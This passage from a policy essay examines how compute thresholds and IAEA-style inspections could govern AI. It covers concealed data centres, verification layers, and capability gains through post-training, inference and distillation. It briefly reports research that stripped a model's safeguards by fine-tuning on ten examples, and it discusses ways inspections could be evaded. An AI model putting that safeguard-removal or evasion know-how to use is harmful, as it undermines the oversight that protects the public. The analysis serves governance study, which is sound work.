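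The 10 MW figure comes from a single public analysis. Its classifier recognised every data centre above that size in the sample and missed all four below it, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish a firm lower limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller data centres.

Electricity records also become less useful for small sites. A data centre can stand out in these records because it draws much the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough to investigate one by one. The same researchers estimated 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much electricity.

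Secret uranium enrichment can be even harder to see from outside. Cochran quotes an estimate that a centrifuge plant able to produce 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year would need less than 100 kilowatts, about the power used by 100 H100s, and about 500 square metres. But inspectors who get inside an enrichment plant can collect tiny particles from its surfaces that can reveal whether it has made highly enriched uranium, whereas a training run leaves no comparable residue on a chip.

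These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the data centre. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could not fully rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that concealment needs much more research. To find hidden sites, inspectors would depend more on information from people such as builders, suppliers and employees, and smaller sites involve fewer such people.

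Inspectors would also have little time. A cluster of 10,000 chips could finish a run of 10^25 operations between two monthly inspections, and one of 100,000 chips could do it in three days. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that inspectors have no warning if they discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. By then they cannot be sure of recovering every copy, whereas they may still recover stolen plutonium even if they discover the theft late.

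### Which tools inspectors could use

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes. She considers whether each counterpart would be technically possible, which institutions it would need, who would support it, and how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail.

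| IAEA tool | Possible AI counterpart | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System, a database that collects news, research papers, images and other public material | A public database on models, developers and hardware | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme, through which states share more than their agreements require | Extra disclosures by developers, such as compute summaries and incident reports | Medium |
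| Physical inventory listing, an itemised list of all nuclear material at a facility | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

The counterpart closest to nuclear accountancy gets the lowest rating. Data centre operators presumably know what hardware they own, but no international body has the power to demand a list, so the obstacle is political. The database could be built without anyone's permission, and Epoch AI's census of chips already serves part of its purpose. Krawec does not take a position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI, but she recommends copying the agency's practice of comparing what states report with what inspectors find and what it learns from other sources.

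Baker and colleagues adapted an IAEA framework to design a complete inspection system. Inspectors would check that declared computing jobs happened as described, that those jobs followed the rules, that declared data centres did nothing else of importance, and that no large data centres remained undeclared. The system would be only about as strong as its weakest check, because a violator would choose the easiest one to evade. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a violation through each of the other checks but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a careful violator would use a hidden data centre and have about a 30% chance of being caught.

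To strengthen every check, Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They describe the layers as largely independent. If three layers were completely independent and each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, together they would have an 87.5% chance. In practice, some layers share weaknesses. For example, a small and loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

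Governments could introduce the measures that rely on people fairly quickly. The technical ones need more research, and Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around them until that research is done. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Ansari notes that its designers meant them to find faults, not to resist tampering. He cites an estimate that secure metering inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

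The six layers are also meant only for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They could help check compliance with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but not with a rule such as MIRI's, which would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

If inspectors cannot establish what a data centre is doing, they could have its power cut and check that it stays off, an option they lack with plutonium. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a reliable last resort for sites already under inspection. It would also stop all legitimate work there, so governments would be reluctant to use it on weak evidence.

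How much uncertainty to accept is a political decision. Daley recalls that in 1963, during talks on a ban on all nuclear tests, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but science did not determine either number. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Parties to an agreement on compute would similarly have to decide what size of undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly.

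Daley also warns that closer inspection can make agreement harder. Records of chips and their use could show a rival how fast a country can expand its computing or which sites do military work. If governments withhold those records, opponents can say that the agreement can't be verified and demand still more access. Baker, writing in 2023, is more hopeful, because nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Data centre locations may be no more sensitive, but inspectors would also need evidence of what the chips were doing. Nobody has yet shown that inspectors could get this evidence from an uncooperative government without learning its other secrets.

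## Capability that training compute does not count

An accurate count of training compute helps a regulator only if training compute still largely determines what a model can do. When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, and more pre-training fairly reliably produced a more capable model. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argued in a joint article in 2025 that this relationship is breaking down, because developers now add much of a model's ability by means other than pre-training. Regulators could lower the threshold if developers had only become better at pre-training, but nobody knows how much capability each operation adds with the newer methods. Google DeepMind has an interest in how governments regulate models, but the argument rests largely on published test scores.

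The laws differ in which operations they count.

| Use of computation | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois | US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating training data with a model (synthetic data) | Counted, unless the data are public | Not mentioned | Not counted |
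| Training a reward model, which grades answers during reinforcement learning | Not counted | Not mentioned | Not counted |
| Training the larger model from which a smaller one is distilled | Not counted | Not mentioned | Not counted |
| Running the finished model | Not counted | Not mentioned | Not counted |

The European column follows the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

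### Computation spent on answers

A model often answers a question better when it can use more computation, either by writing out a long chain of reasoning first or by making many attempts and keeping the best. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a program in 5% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and a test shows whether each one worked. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 64% for 20 attempts and 99% for 100. The gain is usually smaller in practice because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, which makes its attempts less independent.

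These attempts take far less compute than training. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, while training it takes about 6N because training also works backwards through the model. If a model with 40 billion parameters writes 10,000 tokens in each of 100 attempts, it performs about 8 × 10^16 operations. If its training took 3.6 × 10^24 operations, the attempts used about one 45-millionth as many.

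European law counts only computation meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary approach do not cover inference either. He suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 if the model can reason at length or try repeatedly. His numbers are illustrative, and how much training inference can replace must vary between tasks. Repeated attempts help most where checking is quick, as with a software attack, and much less where each check requires a laboratory experiment.

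Adding inference compute to the training total would not solve the problem. After a model is released, users decide how much compute to use on each question, and a total for all users would mainly measure the model's popularity. Its inference compute exceeds its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on (6ND ÷ 2N = 3D), even if its answers are all harmless.

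Software built around a model can also make it more capable without further training. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind give the example of Claude Code, which lets Anthropic's Claude models use programming tools and outside databases.

### Reinforcement learning and GPT-5

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to good results. European law and American state law both count this computation, but they give each operation the same weight as one in pre-training, even though it can have a much larger effect on capability.

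DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps of it. According to Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, those steps took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and OpenAI's o1 scored 77%, and o1's additional training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. This second comparison is less clear, because o1 also uses more computation on each answer and may not have been built from GPT-4o. Still, compute increases of a tenth or a fifth are smaller than the 30% error that the European Commission accepts in a provider's estimate.

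GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that earlier GPT models were each about a hundred times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue the trend.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to new post-training methods that teach models to reason. These methods let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. For example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have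 taken more time, experiments and data than it had while competitors were catching up.

GPT-5's training compute probably falls between the European and American thresholds. It would be below Epoch AI's rough estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4.5. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, the illustrative $22 million for GPT-5 would buy about 3 × 10^25 operations, which is also between the thresholds. But at the same prices, GPT-4.5's $202 million would buy nearly 3 × 10^26, well above Epoch's estimate, so none of these figures is firm. If the estimate for GPT-5 is roughly right, one of the best models of August 2025 would not have met the compute test that three American states have since adopted.

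The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The European count excludes experiments whose only contribution is what researchers learn from them.

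This gap in the count may be partly temporary. Compute for reasoning training has grown about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training has grown four- to fivefold a year. At rates of tenfold every four months and fivefold a year, reasoning training that started at 1% of pre-training would catch up in about ten months. After that, it could grow only as fast as the developer's whole computing budget. For this reason, Epoch AI expected GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. A law would capture that growth only if it counted reinforcement learning, whereas Heim and Koessler advised in 2024 that only pre-training be counted.

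### Data made by other models

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, which Epoch AI and Google DeepMind describe as an unusually large share.

The European Commission expects providers to count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including data they discard. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the computation for all 100. Public synthetic data are exempt because providers may be unable to distinguish them from other public text.

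Other cases are harder to classify. The developer of Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, used models to create whole practice environments, with tasks, tools and marking schemes. OpenAI's researchers credited a reward model, together with a "universal verifier", for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. European providers need not count the compute used to train a reward model, even though the quality of its grading affects what the main model learns.

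### A distilled model counted three ways

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Meta used a similar method to train the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

Suppose a developer has a teacher with 500 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens. Its training took:

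6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The developer then trains a student with 40 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 3% of the teacher's total, the same share as for DistilBERT. If the teacher also processes all 15 trillion tokens to produce outputs for the student to imitate, that takes another 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

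| What the count includes | Total for the student | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | No | No |
| Also the teacher's outputs | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No |
| Also the teacher's training | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes |

Every row describes the same student model, but its legal position depends on the counting rule. The European guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher. They appear to include the compute used to generate its outputs, at least when these are private synthetic data, so the second row is probably the European count. If the developer published the data, that compute would be exempt and the total would fall back to 3.6 × 10^24.

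Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would create other problems. A tiny student that only completes words on a phone would count as a model of more than 10^26 operations if it had the same teacher. Ten students would each be assigned the teacher's full training compute, although the teacher was trained only once. A developer that trains a student on outputs from a competitor's public interface may not know how much compute the competitor used.

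The European guidelines partly avoid the problem when one company makes both the teacher and the student. The European Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's life, and it mentions distillation as one reason for defining "model" so broadly. The provider might therefore have the same duties for the student as for the teacher, whatever the student's own training compute. This is less certain for a student with its own full pre-training run, and the rule does not cover a student that another company trains.

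### The one-third rule for modified models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further. The European Commission treats someone who does so as the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if they use compute "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model". For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

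If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original total, a fixed figure applies instead: a third of 10^25 operations if the original model is in the systemic-risk class, and a third of 10^23 otherwise. The Commission generally regards a model that produces language, images or video as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations.

The new provider's documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and assess the risks.

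The guidelines call the one-third threshold an "indicative criterion". The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they use more than a third of the original compute.

Training that uses too little compute to cross the threshold can still greatly change a model's abilities. The reinforcement learning that raised R1-Zero's score from 10% to 71% took about a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute. An outside company that had done the same to a model published by DeepSeek would not have become a provider on the compute criterion alone.

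A modified model can also cross the systemic-risk threshold without anyone becoming responsible for it. Suppose an outsider adds 2.5 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 8 × 10^24. The total passes 10^25, but the original provider did not make the change, and the modification used only 31% of the original compute, which is below the one-third line. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, since the one-third criterion is only indicative.

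Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than training the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Keeping weights secret therefore does not prevent such changes if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. The same research also succeeded with open-weight models. A company that runs its own model can screen fine-tuning requests or withdraw the service, but it has no such control over weights that people have downloaded.

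### Copying without loss

When a kilogram of plutonium moves from one store to another, the first store has a kilogram less. Nuclear inspectors' material balances depend on this, so they do not work for a model's weights, which can be copied. Someone who sends a copy to another country still has the original, and a thief can take a model without leaving a gap in the owner's inventory. Inspectors can still draw up balances for chips and the time they run, because a chip can be in only one place at a time. Those balances cover how a model was made, but not how many copies exist afterwards.

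Using a copy of a trained model can take far less compute than training it did. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10^14 operations to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. Its initial training took as many operations as writing about 47 billion such answers.

A leaked weapon design is of little use without fissile material, but a trained model already contains the result of the compute used to train it. According to Sastry and colleagues, anyone with moderate knowledge of machine learning could use published weights without paying to train a model. They therefore want strong protection against the theft of weights, and rules in place before weights with dangerous abilities are widely available.

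Chip controls retain some value after a model is published, because a criminal who wants to run thousands of copies at once, or let the model reason for days, still needs a lot of hardware. Ordinary equipment may be enough for a single answer or a short series of attempts. Gomes notes that free programs such as Ollama let people run compressed models on their own computers, where no cloud company can see what they are doing.

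### Count more, regulate use, or accept a delay

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that lawmakers should count more of the work behind a model. The European guidelines are evidence that this is possible, since they already count the compute used to generate private synthetic data and to train any existing weights that a developer merges or builds on. Ansari cites research on four ways to get around a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller trained model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using more compute for inference. The European count appears to cover the first three when one developer does all the work, or when an outsider modifies a model enough to become a provider.

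Even if regulators counted more stages of training, they would still not know how much weight to give each one. In Epoch AI's illustration, $2 million of the new post-training replaced $180 million of pre-training. To reflect this, regulators would have to give each operation in post-training about 90 times the weight of one in pre-training. That ratio would probably fall as developers spent more on post-training, and it would differ for another base model or another skill. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind recommend research into better measures but acknowledge that these relationships are poorly understood.

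Another reply is to add rules for deployment. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control model use and found that fifteen rely on technology major providers already use commercially. Companies that run models for others could, for example, check customers' identities and keep records, as banks do. But identity checks are harder to apply to millions of small automated requests than to a few large training contracts, and monitoring individual questions intrudes on users' privacy.

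Ansari assigned the ratings himself. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Ansari also assumed a cooperative company and users with limited skills. None of the twenty methods was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove any controls built into the model. The evidence therefore supports deployment rules for models that companies host, but gives little reason to expect such rules to work for downloaded weights. Gomes proposes building checks into the chips that run those weights, under an international body with functions like the IAEA's. He acknowledges that older chips without such checks would remain in use during the transition.

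Defenders can also accept that a compute threshold only affects who reaches an ability first and how soon others follow. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may influence "not whether but *when*" abilities become available, and that society would have to use the extra time to prepare. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind still expect new abilities to appear first among the developers that spend most on compute. GPT-5 fits this expectation if one counts OpenAI's whole research budget, but less well if one counts only the final training run, as current laws largely do. A threshold based on a company's total compute might therefore be a better guide to who will be first, but it would not identify which of the company's models needs examining.

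The delay is probably short. Epoch AI expects that within a year of appearing in the leading models, any ability will be widely available through open models that run on a personal computer. That may be long enough to repair known software flaws, but not to build new vaccine factories. Nuclear controls can delay each new state separately, because every country that builds a bomb needs its own fissile material. A compute threshold can delay developers who train their own models, but not people who download a finished one.
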